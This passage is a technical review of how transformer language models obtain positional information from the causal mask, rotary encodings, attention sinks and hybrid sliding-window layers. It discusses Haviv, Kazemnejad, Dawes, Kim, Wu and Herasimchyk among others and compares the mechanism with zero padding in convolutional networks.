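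In untrained models, the probe on raw vectors did worst. Zuo and colleagues conclude that these models contain no absolute position information, which conflicts with the results of Chi and colleagues' probe on random networks. The conclusion doesn't follow. The variance is computed from the raw vector, so any position information in the variance is also in the vector, and the probe must have failed to extract it. This may be because Zuo and colleagues trained their probe on only 1,600 samples, and it could have learned features of the training digits that didn't carry over to the test digits. Chi and colleagues trained theirs on 5,000 batches of 32 sequences of random vectors, which gave it more data and no fixed set of tokens to learn.

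Later layers can use the similarity between neighbouring vectors more easily than the shrinking variance, because attention already compares pairs of vectors and layer normalisation preserves differences in direction. To use the variance, a layer has to detect the changed proportions within a single vector. In Zuo and colleagues' models, the variance also often no longer fell steadily with position.

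Even so, the variance may matter at the start of a text, where the contrast is greatest because the first token's average doesn't shrink. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) argues that this difference in variance causes attention sinks, the tendency of trained language models to give early tokens, especially the first, a large share of their attention. The paper reports that simple changes to the architecture can make the sinks stronger or weaker. If this is right, a trained model can use the variance to recognise the first token even when the variance no longer gives the order of the others.

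## Do trained models without positional encodings learn absolute position or only distance?

Zuo and colleagues studied models that read a few dozen tokens at a time. Haviv and colleagues had already trained much larger NoPE transformers in 2022, with up to 1.3 billion parameters and up to 2,048 tokens per sequence. The training text was a 21-billion-token excerpt from the Pile, a large collection of English text. They compared these models by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 13 means that it is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 13 tokens. The scores for sequences of 1,024 tokens were:

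| Parameters | No encoding | Learned | Sinusoidal | ALiBi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 22.15 | 22.04 | 21.49 | 19.94 |
| 350 million | 16.87 | 16.84 | 16.58 | 15.66 |
| 760 million | 14.29 | 14.21 | 14.04 | 13.53 |
| 1.3 billion | 13.10 | 13.05 | 12.93 | 12.51 |

In the largest model, learned encodings improved perplexity by only 0.05, or 0.4 per cent, over no encodings. ALiBi improved it by 4.5 per cent, and by 10 per cent in the smallest model. ALiBi's advantage also grew with text length, from 0.33 at 256 tokens to 0.81 at 2,048. The gap between learned encodings and none grew too, from 0.04 to 0.15, although Haviv and colleagues describe it as almost constant. They give no range across training runs for these models, so the increase could be due to chance.

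These scores could mean that a NoPE transformer infers absolute position so well that learned encodings add nothing, or that absolute position is of little use for predicting the next word. ALiBi's lead suggests that distance between tokens is more useful, but perplexity can't show what a NoPE transformer has learned.

### Reading position from the layers

The probe found absolute position in the 1.3-billion-parameter NoPE transformer. It did no better than chance in the first of the model's 24 layers. Within four layers, it predicted position more accurately than it did for the ALiBi model, and by the middle layers about as accurately as for the model with learned encodings. Causal averaging should leave some trace of position even in the first layer, so the probe may have missed a weak signal there.

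Its predictions became less accurate later in the sequence, as we would expect if the model gets position from averages over the prefix. In the last layers, position became harder to read from every model, including those with explicit encodings.

The ALiBi model has the same causal mask, so it could in principle count tokens in the same way. It may have contained less information about absolute position because its penalties on distant tokens restrict many heads to a recent stretch of text. The length of that stretch hardly changes as the text continues, so an average over it depends little on how much text came before. Counting may also have been less useful because ALiBi already supplied the distances.

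To check that the causal mask was responsible, Haviv and colleagues trained masked language models, which don't have one. "Masked" here refers to words hidden behind a placeholder, which the model predicts from the words on both sides. On sequences of 128 tokens, the model without positional encodings had a perplexity of 147.18, compared with 4.06 for learned encodings and 4.00 for ALiBi.

Permutation equivariance explains why the failure was so severe. All the placeholders start with the same vector, and without a causal mask or positional encodings they also end with the same vector, so the model makes the same prediction for every placeholder. The failure is good evidence that the NoPE language models get the positional information they need from the causal mask. But removing the mask takes away word order and distance as well as absolute position, so the result doesn't show which of these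 the models use.

### What shuffling the prefix shows

When Haviv and colleagues shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen target, a trained NoPE transformer's average loss on the target rose from about 4 to about 11. These losses are probably in bits, since a perplexity of 13.10 corresponds to 3.7 bits, close to the unshuffled loss. If so, perplexity rose from about 16 to about 2,000.

Haviv and colleagues conclude that the model uses the positional information it acquires. The model clearly uses word order, but it does not necessarily use absolute position. A model that predicts each word only from the word just before it would work the same way at word 10 as at word 1,000, yet shuffling the text would ruin its predictions because the preceding word would usually be the wrong one. Shuffled text is also unlike anything in the training data, which could raise the loss further. A test of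 absolute position would have to leave the recent words in order and change only how many tokens precede them.

### Comparing attention patterns

Kazemnejad and colleagues instead examined where trained NoPE transformers attend. They had proved that such a model can represent both absolute and relative position, and they wanted to know which one it learns in training. They compared its attention patterns with those of models each trained with one of four explicit encodings: sinusoidal, rotary, ALiBi and the relative encoding from T5, an earlier language model. T5's encoding adds a learned number to each attention score that depends on the distance between the two tokens. All distances beyond a threshold share one number.

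To compare two heads, Kazemnejad and colleagues calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their attention weights at each position. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two sets of weights and $M$ is their average, this is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\frac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}.$$

With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 when the heads attend identically and 1 when they attend to entirely different tokens. If one head puts all its weight on the previous token and the other splits its weight evenly between the previous token and the first token, the divergence is 0.31. Kazemnejad and colleagues averaged the divergence over all positions. They then took the smallest average among all pairs of heads with one from each model as the distance between the two models at that layer.

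They ran this comparison on SCAN, where a model translates commands such as "jump twice and run left" into a sequence of actions. In every layer, the NoPE transformer was closest to the model with T5's encoding and furthest from those with sinusoidal and rotary encodings. Kazemnejad and colleagues therefore suggest that a NoPE transformer learns to represent relative position.

The measure weakly supports that conclusion, partly because it uses only the most similar pair of heads in each layer. Two models could count as close because each has one head that attends to the previous token, even if all their other heads differ.

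The result in the first layer also can't be due to a relative encoding. That layer computes its queries and keys directly from the token embeddings, so in a NoPE transformer the score between two tokens is the same however far apart they are. At least some of the resemblance to T5 must therefore have another cause. Both models may look similar because they mix short-range and long-range heads, which Kazemnejad and colleagues also observed, whereas ALiBi pushes attention towards recent tokens. Rotary encoding is also relative, yet it was among the least similar to NoPE, so the comparison doesn't separate relative encodings from absolute ones.

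### Performance on longer inputs

The same study tested whether models could handle longer inputs than those in training. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with about 107 million parameters from scratch on each of ten tasks, using three random seeds for each combination of task and encoding. The tasks included copying words, adding numbers, sorting and deciding whether a list contains an even number of 1s. For the eight tasks whose data they generated, inputs usually had lengths of up to 20 in training and up to 40 in testing. The other two tasks used existing datasets, one of them SCAN, that were already split into shorter and longer examples.

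Nearly all models were close to perfect on lengths seen in training. On longer inputs, the NoPE transformers had the best average rank over the ten tasks, followed by those with T5's encoding. ALiBi ranked in the middle, and sinusoidal and rotary encodings ranked poorly. Rankings don't show how large the differences were.

Good performance on longer inputs is only weak evidence that a NoPE transformer relies on distance. A model that relied on particular positions would have trouble with positions it had never met, while the distance from one token to the next stays the same in a longer text. But rotary models also receive distances, and they generalised about as badly as models with sinusoidal encodings. NoPE transformers also don't generalise reliably. Huang and colleagues found that they failed to copy longer strings that had no repeated tokens.

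### Do the two findings conflict?

Haviv and colleagues found absolute position in a NoPE transformer's activations, while Kazemnejad and colleagues found attention that resembles a relative encoding. Both findings can hold for the same model. In a construction by Kazemnejad and colleagues, each token's vector contains its position $i$, and a later head uses it only to favour recent tokens. A probe could read the absolute position perfectly, even though the head would attend exactly as if it had an ALiBi penalty.

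A researcher describing this head could ignore the absolute position in the vectors, because the same description would apply at token 100 and token 1,000. Only the first few tokens would differ, because the prefix there is too short for the full pattern. Absolute position would matter if a later layer used $i$ for something else, such as behaving differently in the first hundred tokens. Neither a probe nor a comparison of average attention patterns can rule that out.

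A trained model may learn a signal that is neither purely absolute nor purely relative. For example, when attention is even, the similarity between two running averages depends on the ratio of their positions. A preference for recent tokens based on this similarity would be sharp near the start of a text and flatter later, so a head using it would behave differently at token 100 and token 1,000 without using absolute position directly.

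Another difference is that Haviv and colleagues' model learned to predict ordinary text in sequences of about a thousand tokens, while the other group's models learned short artificial tasks. Haviv and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence about language models, but they don't show whether any attention head uses the position that the probe found.

### Models that mix local and global layers

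Hybrid models show more clearly what a NoPE layer needs, because some of their other layers supply distance in another way. These models were designed to reduce the computation that long texts require. Half or more of their layers are local, meaning they focus on recent text, while the remaining global layers can attend to everything so far. One common local design is sliding window attention, in which each token attends only to itself and a fixed number of tokens just before it. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent shift in the global layers from rotary encodings to no positional encoding.

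They also report that Puvvada and colleagues (2025), in *SWAN-GPT*, trained probes to predict absolute position from two kinds of model. The probes succeeded when every layer was a global NoPE layer, but failed when global NoPE layers alternated with sliding-window layers.

A window layer can't count positions far into a text. With a window of 128 tokens, it averages over 128 tokens at both token 200 and token 20,000, so only the first 127 tokens have shorter averages that could reveal their position. A hybrid's global layers have a causal mask and average over ever longer prefixes, so the architecture allows a hybrid to count. But training apparently didn't produce a count that the probe could read. The ALiBi model in the earlier experiment also contained less information about absolute position than the NoPE transformer. Both results suggest that models develop a weaker absolute position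 signal when they can get distance more easily, although a failed probe doesn't prove that the signal is absent.

### How a window supplies distance

Dawes and colleagues explain how the global layers get distance from the local ones. Suppose a window layer attends evenly to $w$ tokens, and the vectors it averages have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Two outputs at distance $d$ then share $w-d$ of these vectors. Each shared vector contributes $1/w^2$ to the dot product, and each output has length $1/\sqrt w$, so for distances up to $w$

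$$\cos=\frac{(w-d)/w^2}{(1/\sqrt w)(1/\sqrt w)}=1-\frac dw.$$

Beyond that distance the windows don't overlap and the cosine is 0. With a full window, the formula contains no position, unlike the corresponding one for averages over the whole prefix:

| Distance | Window of 128, any token | Whole prefix, token 1,000 | Whole prefix, token 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.992 | 0.9995 | 0.9999 |
| 10 | 0.922 | 0.995 | 0.9994 |
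| 64 | 0.500 | 0.967 | 0.996 |
| 128 | 0 | 0.934 | 0.992 |

At token 8,000, averages over the whole prefix barely distinguish a token 10 places back from one 128 places back. Averages over the window distinguish them as well there as at token 1,000. They can't distinguish distances of 200 and 5,000, because the cosine is 0 for both. A second window layer roughly doubles the range, because it averages the outputs of the first.

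A later layer's attention scores can reflect this similarity only after training aligns that layer's query and key matrices. Dawes and colleagues therefore predicted that the similarity pattern would be present from the start and that the corresponding pattern in the global layers' scores would appear during training.

They tested this in hybrid models with 120 million and 350 million parameters, which alternated window layers with global NoPE layers. They trained the smaller models on 12 billion tokens and the larger ones on 24 billion, in sequences of 8,192 tokens, and varied the window from 64 to 4,096 tokens.

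In untrained models with a window of 128, the similarity between window outputs fell with distance in the same way at every measured position. A global NoPE layer's outputs became so similar late in the sequence that most distances were impossible to tell apart. The residual stream's bias toward nearby tokens grew during training and was stronger in deeper layers. Attention scores in the global layers depended only weakly on distance at first, then began to favour recent tokens early in training. These scores are more direct evidence than a probe can give, because they determine how much a head attends to each token.

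The operations between a window layer and the next global layer could have erased the pattern. In the trained 350-million-parameter model with a window of 128, the feed-forward layers weakened it, as did adding each layer's output to the residual stream. Normalisation strengthened it, and the window layers strengthened it most.

### How strong is the evidence from the hybrids?

Most of these window layers used rotary encodings, which can themselves favour nearby tokens. Dawes and colleagues therefore trained other hybrids with no positional encoding in any layer. Similarity again fell more steeply with distance when windows were smaller, as the formula predicts, and the effect was clearer than with rotary encodings.

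Nearby words in ordinary text are also related in meaning, which could make their vectors similar even if the window had no effect. To check this, they repeated the measurements on random tokens. The residual stream still showed a preference for nearby tokens, and the preference still grew with training. This preference carried over to the attention scores less consistently than with ordinary text, so the trained heads may rely on regularities in language as well as on the window.

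Smaller windows also gave better predictions, even though they required less computation. Hybrids with no positional encoding anywhere failed to learn language effectively when their windows were large. Dawes and colleagues suggest that the distance signal had become too weak. But changing the window also changes how much text a layer can read, and they acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect on the loss. The failure is surprising because Haviv and colleagues' NoPE transformers, which had no windows, learned well. Their sequences were at most 2,048 tokens long, a quarter of the length Dawes and colleagues used, which may explain the difference.

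The main question for position-independent circuits is whether a trained hybrid behaves the same at every absolute position. Dawes and colleagues' measurements don't settle this, because they averaged the trained models' results over tokens 4,352 to 8,191. That average leaves out the first half of the sequence and would hide any difference between early and late tokens within the range. They separated results by position only for untrained models. The failed probes in *SWAN-GPT* point towards position-independence, but comparing trained attention scores at different positions would be a better test.

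### Current large models

Large models now use hybrids of this kind too. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model that Moonshot released in July 2026, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and handles texts of up to a million tokens. The report ranks it behind the strongest proprietary models but ahead of the other systems tested. The model's local layers use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) instead of a sliding window.

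According to *Kimi K3*, by the developers of the inference software SGLang, 69 of the model's 93 layers use KDA and the other 24 attend to the whole prefix. None has an explicit positional encoding. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls Kimi K3 the first frontier-level model he knows of that uses NoPE in every layer. He says other recent designs tend to keep rotary encodings in their local layers and use NoPE only in the global ones.

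A KDA layer keeps a fixed-size memory instead of a list of earlier tokens. At every token, it shrinks the memory's existing contents and then writes in the new information. Information from a distant token has been through more updates than information from a recent one, and SGLang gives this as the reason the model can do without rotary encodings.

Dawes and colleagues simplify the process to a memory that keeps a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of its contents at each step. Under this assumption, the cosine between two outputs at distance $d$ is about $\lambda^d$. If $\lambda$ is 0.99, the cosine is about 0.90 at a distance of 10 and 0.37 at a distance of 100, regardless of where the tokens are in the text. In trained hybrids with 120 million and 350 million parameters, KDA layers produced the same general pattern as window layers, and the global layers again learned to favour recent tokens.

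A decaying memory can also contain some absolute position. Suppose the simplified memory starts at 0 and every token writes the value 1. After $t$ tokens it contains $1-\lambda^t$. If $\lambda$ is 0.99, that is 0.63 at token 100 and 0.99 at token 459, after which it hardly changes. If $\lambda$ is 0.9999, the memory takes about 10,000 tokens to reach 0.63, so one that fades slowly enough could indicate position far into a text. In the actual model, the fraction kept varies with the input and between parts of the memory. SGLang mentions a lower limit on this fraction, which keeps the calculations stable, but no upper limit below 1. The architecture therefore permits some counting, but neither SGLang nor Raschka reports probing Kimi K3 for it.

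Its global layers could also count tokens by averaging over the whole prefix. Raschka reports that Moonshot released the successor, K3.1 Pro, in November 2026 with the same 69 KDA layers, but with a learned selector that limits each token in the other 24 layers to at most 2,048 earlier positions. An average over 2,048 tokens has the same denominator at token 3,000 as at token 1,000,000, so it would no longer reveal the size of the prefix beyond the first 2,048 tokens. The selector could still create a difference between early and late tokens, depending on which positions it chooses.

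## Does the causal mask still matter when a model has rotary encodings?

Kimi K3 is unusual because it has no positional encoding. Most current language models use rotary encodings, which supply distance directly, so they have less need to extract position from the causal mask. But the mask still changes how many tokens each position can average over. Kim and colleagues proved that causal attention and normalisation produce a recency bias in models without positional encodings. They also looked for effects of the mask in rotary models.

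### Why rotary scores should depend only on distance

A rotary encoding splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow on a plane. It turns the arrows of token $i$ through an angle $i\theta$, where $\theta$ is fixed for each pair. If the query's arrow has length $|q|$ and angle $a$ before turning, and the key's has length $|k|$ and angle $b$, then the pair adds

$$|q|\,|k|\cos\big(a-b+(i-j)\theta\big)$$

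to the score of token $i$ with token $j$. The positions appear only as a difference. If $\theta$ is 10 degrees, the encoding turns tokens 5 and 3 through 50 and 30 degrees, and tokens 105 and 103 through 1,050 and 1,030 degrees. Both differences are 20 degrees, so the same two words get the same score in both places.

We can put the scores in a table with one row for each attending token and one column for each token it can attend to. Each diagonal contains pairs that are the same distance apart, such as every token and the one before it. The scores on a diagonal vary with the words, but their averages over many texts should be equal as long as the arrows have the same typical lengths and angles at every position.

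With rotary encodings, the average attention score between two tokens in the first layer depends only on the distance between them, as long as texts use much the same words early and late, because the queries and keys come straight from the token embeddings. The causal mask changes this by the second layer, where each token's vector also contains an average over its prefix. The typical vector therefore depends on position, and a rotation that depends only on distance can't remove that dependence.

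The similarity between running averages shows the effect on a small scale. With even attention, the cosine between the averages at tokens $i$ and $j$ is $\sqrt{j/i}$. Treating these cosines as scores for a text of four tokens gives:

| Distance | Tokens | Score | Score minus the diagonal's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 1 | 0.71 | −0.09 |
| 1 | 3 and 2 | 0.82 | +0.02 |
| 1 | 4 and 3 | 0.87 | +0.07 |
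| 2 | 3 and 1 | 0.58 | −0.06 |
| 2 | 4 and 2 | 0.71 | +0.06 |

Rotating the vectors would multiply all the scores at distance 1 by about the same factor, so that diagonal would still slope upwards.

### Scores in Llama, Phi and Qwen

Kim and colleagues first simulated a rotary model with no learned weights and gave it random vectors. In the first layer, the average attention scores showed no pattern, because independent random vectors don't match on average at any angle. In the second layer, the scores varied with distance, because the first layer's outputs average some of the same vectors, and the encoding rotates these shared vectors by different amounts at different positions. The earliest keys also had different scores from later keys at the same distance from the query, so the scores didn't depend on distance alone. This difference disappeared when the researchers removed the causal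 mask and let every token attend to the whole sequence, as in an encoder.

That control shows that the mask causes the effect in the simulation. However, the simulation scaled every vector to length 1, which keeps attention fairly even. The usual layer normalisation would probably weaken the effect, as it did without rotary encodings.

They then tested three open models released in 2024 and 2025: Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B. They ran 1,000 texts of 1,024 tokens through each, averaged the attention scores over texts and heads, and subtracted each diagonal's mean to remove anything that depends on distance alone. A pattern remained in every layer they examined except the first. Its values lay within about ±1, while the scores typically ranged over about ±10.

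The pattern is absent from the first layer, where the scores depend directly on the words. This suggests that it does not arise only because texts begin with different words from those in the middle.

A value of 1 is large enough to matter, because softmax exponentiates the scores, and raising one token's score by 1 multiplies its weight relative to the others by about 2.7. But the range of ±1 doesn't translate directly into a change in attention, because softmax cancels any part of the pattern that depends only on the attending token. Averaging over heads can also cancel opposite patterns, though, so some individual heads may depend on position much more than the average does.

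Attention sinks make the pattern harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues note that heavy attention to the first token reduced the contrast in the rest of their heat maps, so they set the colour scale using only the middle 98 per cent of values. In a text of 1,024 tokens, only 0.2 per cent of pairs have the first token as the key, so the quoted range may exclude them all.

They also describe the pattern as emphasising the first few keys. A sink spread over several tokens would produce this emphasis, whereas the recency bias in their theory would lower the scores of the earliest keys, as in the table above. So sinks may explain more of the pattern than the averaging in the simulation does. Either way, attention does not depend only on relative position. Without a special start token, a rotary model can distinguish a text's first token only through the mask or the wording.

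Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show any effect on performance or on the handling of longer texts. These tests appear only in the first version of their paper, from September 2025. The version published in 2026 lists the interaction between rotary encodings and the mask as unexamined. The heat maps are best treated as preliminary evidence.

### How influence moves towards the first token

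Attention scores don't show where the information in a token's vector originally came from. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces this information back to the input tokens by multiplying together the attention weights of successive layers. The result, cumulative attention, is the share of each token's final vector that comes from each input token.

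Some researchers represent the causal mask as a graph with an arrow from each token to every token that may attend to it. Paths lead from the first token to all the others, but none lead back to it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) also uses this graph and attributes position bias to the mask, on the grounds that a sequence of words has no such bias in itself.

The first token's share of each later token's vector therefore grows from layer to layer. Softmax never gives a permitted token a weight of exactly zero, so in each layer every later token draws at least a small fraction $\varepsilon$ from the first token, which attends only to itself. The share that comes from all other tokens is therefore multiplied by at most $1-\varepsilon$ in each layer. Wu and colleagues prove that, with enough layers, cumulative attention collapses onto the first token. The proof assumes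 that the weights stay bounded, so that $\varepsilon$ doesn't vanish with depth, and it covers only attention layers, without residual connections or feed-forward layers. Sliding windows slow the collapse but don't prevent it.

Rotary encodings can oppose this drift by favouring nearby tokens. For $t+1$ layers, Wu and colleagues estimate the influence of a token $d$ places back, up to constant factors, as

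$$\binom{t+d}{d}\,e^{-c\,d^2\theta^2}.$$

The first factor counts the routes by which information can travel $d$ places through the layers. The second comes from the rotary encoding. Its derivation assumes that the model uses only its slowest-turning pair of dimensions, for which $\theta$ is about 1/10,000 of a radian per token, because other research suggests that language models rely mainly on slow pairs.

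The number of routes increases with distance, while the rotary factor decreases. If we set $c$ to 1, the estimate for a 32-layer network peaks about 39,000 tokens back. But the result only applies while the total rotation stays below half a turn, or up to about 31,000 tokens, so within that range the estimate keeps rising back to the first token. An ALiBi penalty of 0.1 per token puts the peak about 295 tokens back. Under these assumptions, a rotary encoding does little to counter the mask's bias toward the start of the text.

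Wu and colleagues tested the general pattern in small attention-only networks. Each input had eight labeled items followed by a query, and the network had to give the label of the item that matched the query. Deeper networks retrieved early items better than late ones, even though the match was equally likely to be in any position during training. Rotary encodings reduced this bias somewhat, and an ALiBi-style penalty reduced it more.

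In another experiment, the matching item was always either first or last during training. Two-layer networks with a causal mask and no positional encoding learned to favour the first item but not the last, whereas networks with sinusoidal or rotary encodings learned both. Wu and colleagues conclude that the mask only produces a bias towards early tokens, contrary to Kazemnejad and colleagues' suggestion that it could imitate a positional encoding.

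This conclusion is too strong. The construction by Kazemnejad and colleagues needs a feed-forward layer to turn $1/t$ into a position before the next attention layer, but these networks had no feed-forward layer there. The success of the rotary networks doesn't show that they contained absolute position either. All the inputs had the same length and ended with the query, so distance from the query was enough to identify the first and last items.

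### What residual connections change

Large transformers don't show the complete collapse that attention-only theory predicts. In *A Residual-Aware Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, the February 2026 version of their structural theory, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues attribute this to residual connections. In their model, a fraction $\lambda$ of each token's vector comes from attention in a given layer, and the remaining $1-\lambda$ comes from the token's existing vector. Wu and colleagues' model is the special case in which $\lambda$ is always 1.

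For four tokens with even attention, the shares of the last token's vector that come from each input are:

| Network | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, $\lambda=1$ | 84.6% | 12.5% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| 4 layers, $\lambda=1/2$ | 49.1% | 22.2% | 13.5% | 15.3% |
| 8 layers, $\lambda=1$ | 98.9% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 8 layers, $\lambda=1/2$ | 79.3% | 13.6% | 4.7% | 2.3% |

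With residual connections, the four-layer network has a U-shaped pattern in which the third token contributes least. In the eight-layer network, influence is collapsing onto the first token, because a constant $\lambda$ of 1/2 slows the collapse but doesn't prevent it. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that this collapse happens if the sum of $\lambda$ over all layers is infinite, and doesn't if the sum is finite. If $\lambda$ started at 1/2 and halved with each layer, the sum would be 1, and the last token in this example would always keep at least 41 per cent of its own vector.

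That result concerns networks with infinitely many layers. For networks of ordinary depth, they assume that, on average, a later token never gives more total weight to any initial stretch of text than an earlier token does. At most one comparison in a million violated this condition in the models they measured. They prove that, under this condition, each additional layer moves influence towards the start, while stronger residual connections keep more of it near the end.

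They measured $\lambda$ in five pretrained models with 7 to 176 billion parameters and found that it usually fell with depth. They tested the theory by comparing its predictions with how strongly small changes in each input embedding affected the probability of the predicted next token.

| Model | Rank correlation, attention only | Rank correlation, with residual connections |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-176B | −0.57 | 0.91 |
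| MPT-7B | −0.43 | 0.88 |

The improvement is good evidence that residual connections shape these models' position bias. But the values of $\lambda$ came from trained networks, so the predicted curve depends on training as well as architecture. The calculation also leaves out most of the tokens' content. When Herasimchyk and colleagues added a simple term for how much tokens attend to themselves, the correlations fell to 0.83 and 0.53, although the predicted overall spread of influence in BLOOM came closer to the measured spread.

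These experiments used models with ALiBi. The theorem about infinite depth covers any positional encoding, but the February paper's finite-depth result about encodings applies only to those that add a bias to the scores, and rotary encodings change the scores by rotation instead. The Qwen2 model that Chowdhury tested has rotary encodings and had a broad U-shaped curve both before and after training, so rotary encodings evidently don't prevent this pattern.

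The positional bias also doesn't seem to depend much on the particular text. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) measured how much each layer draws on words at different distances from the prediction and found stable profiles across inputs. According to Herasimchyk and colleagues, the study found the biases even when the words were scrambled. Because it grouped words by relative position, it can't show whether a layer behaves differently at token 100 and token 1,000.

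### How an attention sink can supply absolute position

A rotary encoding gives the distances between tokens, so it can reveal absolute position only if the model has a known point to measure from. Attention sinks suggest that many models can recognise the first token, which could serve as that point. Wu and colleagues relate sinks to the first token's place in the attention graph, from which information can reach every other token. They cite experiments by Gu and colleagues in which models with sliding windows had a sink at the first token of the text but not at the first token of each window. When several opening tokens could attend to one another, each became a sink.

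Once a head can pick out the first token, the current token's absolute position is its distance from the first token plus one. Suppose a slowly rotating pair of dimensions adds 8 to the first token's attention score when the query and key vectors in that pair are aligned. If the pair turns by 1/10,000 of a radian per token, it adds 7.96 at a distance of 1,000 tokens and 4.32 at 10,000.

The sink can reveal position even if its score stays constant, because tokens later in the text attend to more tokens, which reduces the sink's share. If the first token's score exceeds every other token's by 8, its attention weight is 97 per cent at token 100, 75 per cent at token 1,000 and 23 per cent at token 10,000. A later layer could estimate position from how much of the first token's value the head outputs. This is similar to the $1/t$ construction, but the signal stays large much further into the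 text. These calculations show only what the architecture permits, and neither Kim and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tested whether trained models use sinks to track position.

### What follows for deployed models

In the first layer, a rotary encoding guarantees that attention depends only on content and distance, but later layers receive vectors that the mask may already have made dependent on position. This argument applies to any causal transformer whose early layers average over the whole prefix, including models much larger than those Kim and colleagues tested, but we can't infer the size of the effect from it. Their measurements come from three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and texts of about a thousand tokens, and current frontier models read far longer texts.

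The effect is probably largest near the beginning of a text, where averages over the prefix change fastest. Hybrid models that use rotary encodings only in sliding-window layers should be less affected in those layers once the window is full. In any of these models, training can strengthen or suppress the signal, and the average scores don't show whether changing the signal would alter the model's answer.

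## How far does the comparison between padding and the causal mask hold?

Zero padding and the causal mask both give a network information about position by treating an edge of the input differently. Researchers have mostly studied them separately. In *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, Mannes (2026) mentions the padding results of Islam and colleagues alongside the NoPE results of Kazemnejad and colleagues, as signs that networks can do without explicit position signals, but doesn't compare the mechanisms. No paper appears to compare them point by point, so the table below combines findings from the two literatures.

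| | Zero padding | Causal mask |
|---|---|---|
| Original purpose | Keeps the output as large as the input | Hides the tokens the model has to predict |
| Symmetry it breaks | Translation equivariance | Permutation equivariance |
| Position available without it | Relative | None, unless the model has a positional encoding |
| Edges it marks | Every border | The start of the text |
| Reach in one layer | $(k-1)/2$ cells for a kernel of width $k$ | The whole prefix |
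| Effect near the edge | A sum loses some of its terms | An average has fewer terms |
| Identical inputs | Reveal location | Hide position, unless there is an anchor |
| Can designers replace it? | Yes, with another kind of padding | Not while the model learns by predicting the next token |

### Why depth helps in both cases

The probes of Islam and colleagues and of Haviv and colleagues both recover position poorly from a network's first layers and better from later ones, but for different reasons. A convolutional network needs depth to carry the signal from the border to the interior. A causal transformer's first layer already averages over the whole prefix, so later layers don't have to carry the signal further and can only convert a faint trace into a form that a probe or an attention head can read.

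Training strengthens the signal in both cases. *Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features* (2022) reports that the pattern left by padding was significantly stronger in every pretrained network it examined than in the same network before training. In the hybrid language models of Dawes and colleagues, the preference for nearby tokens grew with training.

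A convolution's kernel distinguishes left from right even when its weights are random, whereas a NoPE transformer has to learn to use the order that the mask provides. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) argues that position information can develop only at a limited rate in a NoPE transformer. In its experiment on 16 billion tokens of web text, a model with rotary encodings had a lower loss than a NoPE transformer throughout training.

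### Location and order

Padding adds absolute position to a convolutional network, whose kernels already supply relative position, while the causal mask can be a transformer's only source of order. The closest parallel to a padded convolutional network is therefore a language model with rotary encodings rather than a NoPE transformer, because the rotary encodings supply relative position and the mask adds some absolute position.

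Padding marks both ends of every row and column, so a pixel's features can show that it is near the middle of the image. The causal mask shows how much text came before a token but not how much will follow, so it doesn't show whether the token is halfway through the text or at the end.

The difference in reach between padding and the causal mask matters most for circuits. Padding has no effect on pixels far enough from the border, but the mask in full causal attention affects every token, because each token has a longer prefix than the one before.

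Sliding window attention is more like a convolution in this respect. If a model has $L$ layers, each with a window of $w$ tokens, and no absolute encodings, the start of the text can't affect any token after position $L(w-1)$. With 32 layers and windows of 128 tokens, this limit is position 4,064. A single global layer removes the limit, and the hybrid models described earlier all have several.

### Softmax as renormalised padding

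Suppose an attention head gives equal weight to every token it can read, in a text of $n$ tokens. We can describe this as a convolution whose kernel looks only to the left, is as long as the text and has weights of $1/n$. At token $t$, only $t$ of the kernel's cells cover real tokens, and padded zeros fill the rest. Partial convolution would correct for the zeros by multiplying the output by $n/t$, which gives exactly what the attention head computes:

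$$\frac nt\cdot\frac1n\sum_{j\le t}v_j=\frac1t\sum_{j\le t}v_j.$$

The correction reverses which inputs reveal position. For a text of five tokens, the outputs are:

| | Every token has the value 1 | First token 1, the rest 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero padding | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Causal attention | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25, 0.2 |

Identical tokens are enough to reveal position with zero padding, whereas causal attention needs an anchor, here the first token.

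When the weights are unequal, softmax corrects for the edge more thoroughly than partial convolution. Suppose a kernel gives a token's left neighbour a weight of 1 and the token itself a weight of 2. On a row of 1s, it outputs 3 in the interior. At the first token, zero padding gives 2 and partial convolution doubles this to 4, so both outputs still differ from the interior. Softmax divides by the total weight on real tokens, which gives 3/3 = 1 in the interior and 2/2 = 1 at the edge.

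A language model can also use something closer to ordinary zero padding. *StableMask* (Yin, He and colleagues, 2024) fills the places of later tokens with artificial scores before the softmax, then sets the resulting weights to zero. These places use up some of the attention but contribute nothing, so the weights on real tokens add up to less than one. If all the scores are equal, the weights for token $t$ add up to $t/n$, as in the zero-padding row above.

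Yin and colleagues prove that the first layer of such a model can recover absolute position, and that its outputs differ even when all the tokens are identical. In their tests, models with only relative encodings did poorly on tasks where the inputs were constant and the answers depended on absolute position, and the new mask fixed the problem. The method needs a fixed $n$, so when the model generates text, a token added at the end has to stand in for all the unused positions up to the training length.

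### Vision transformers that take position from padding

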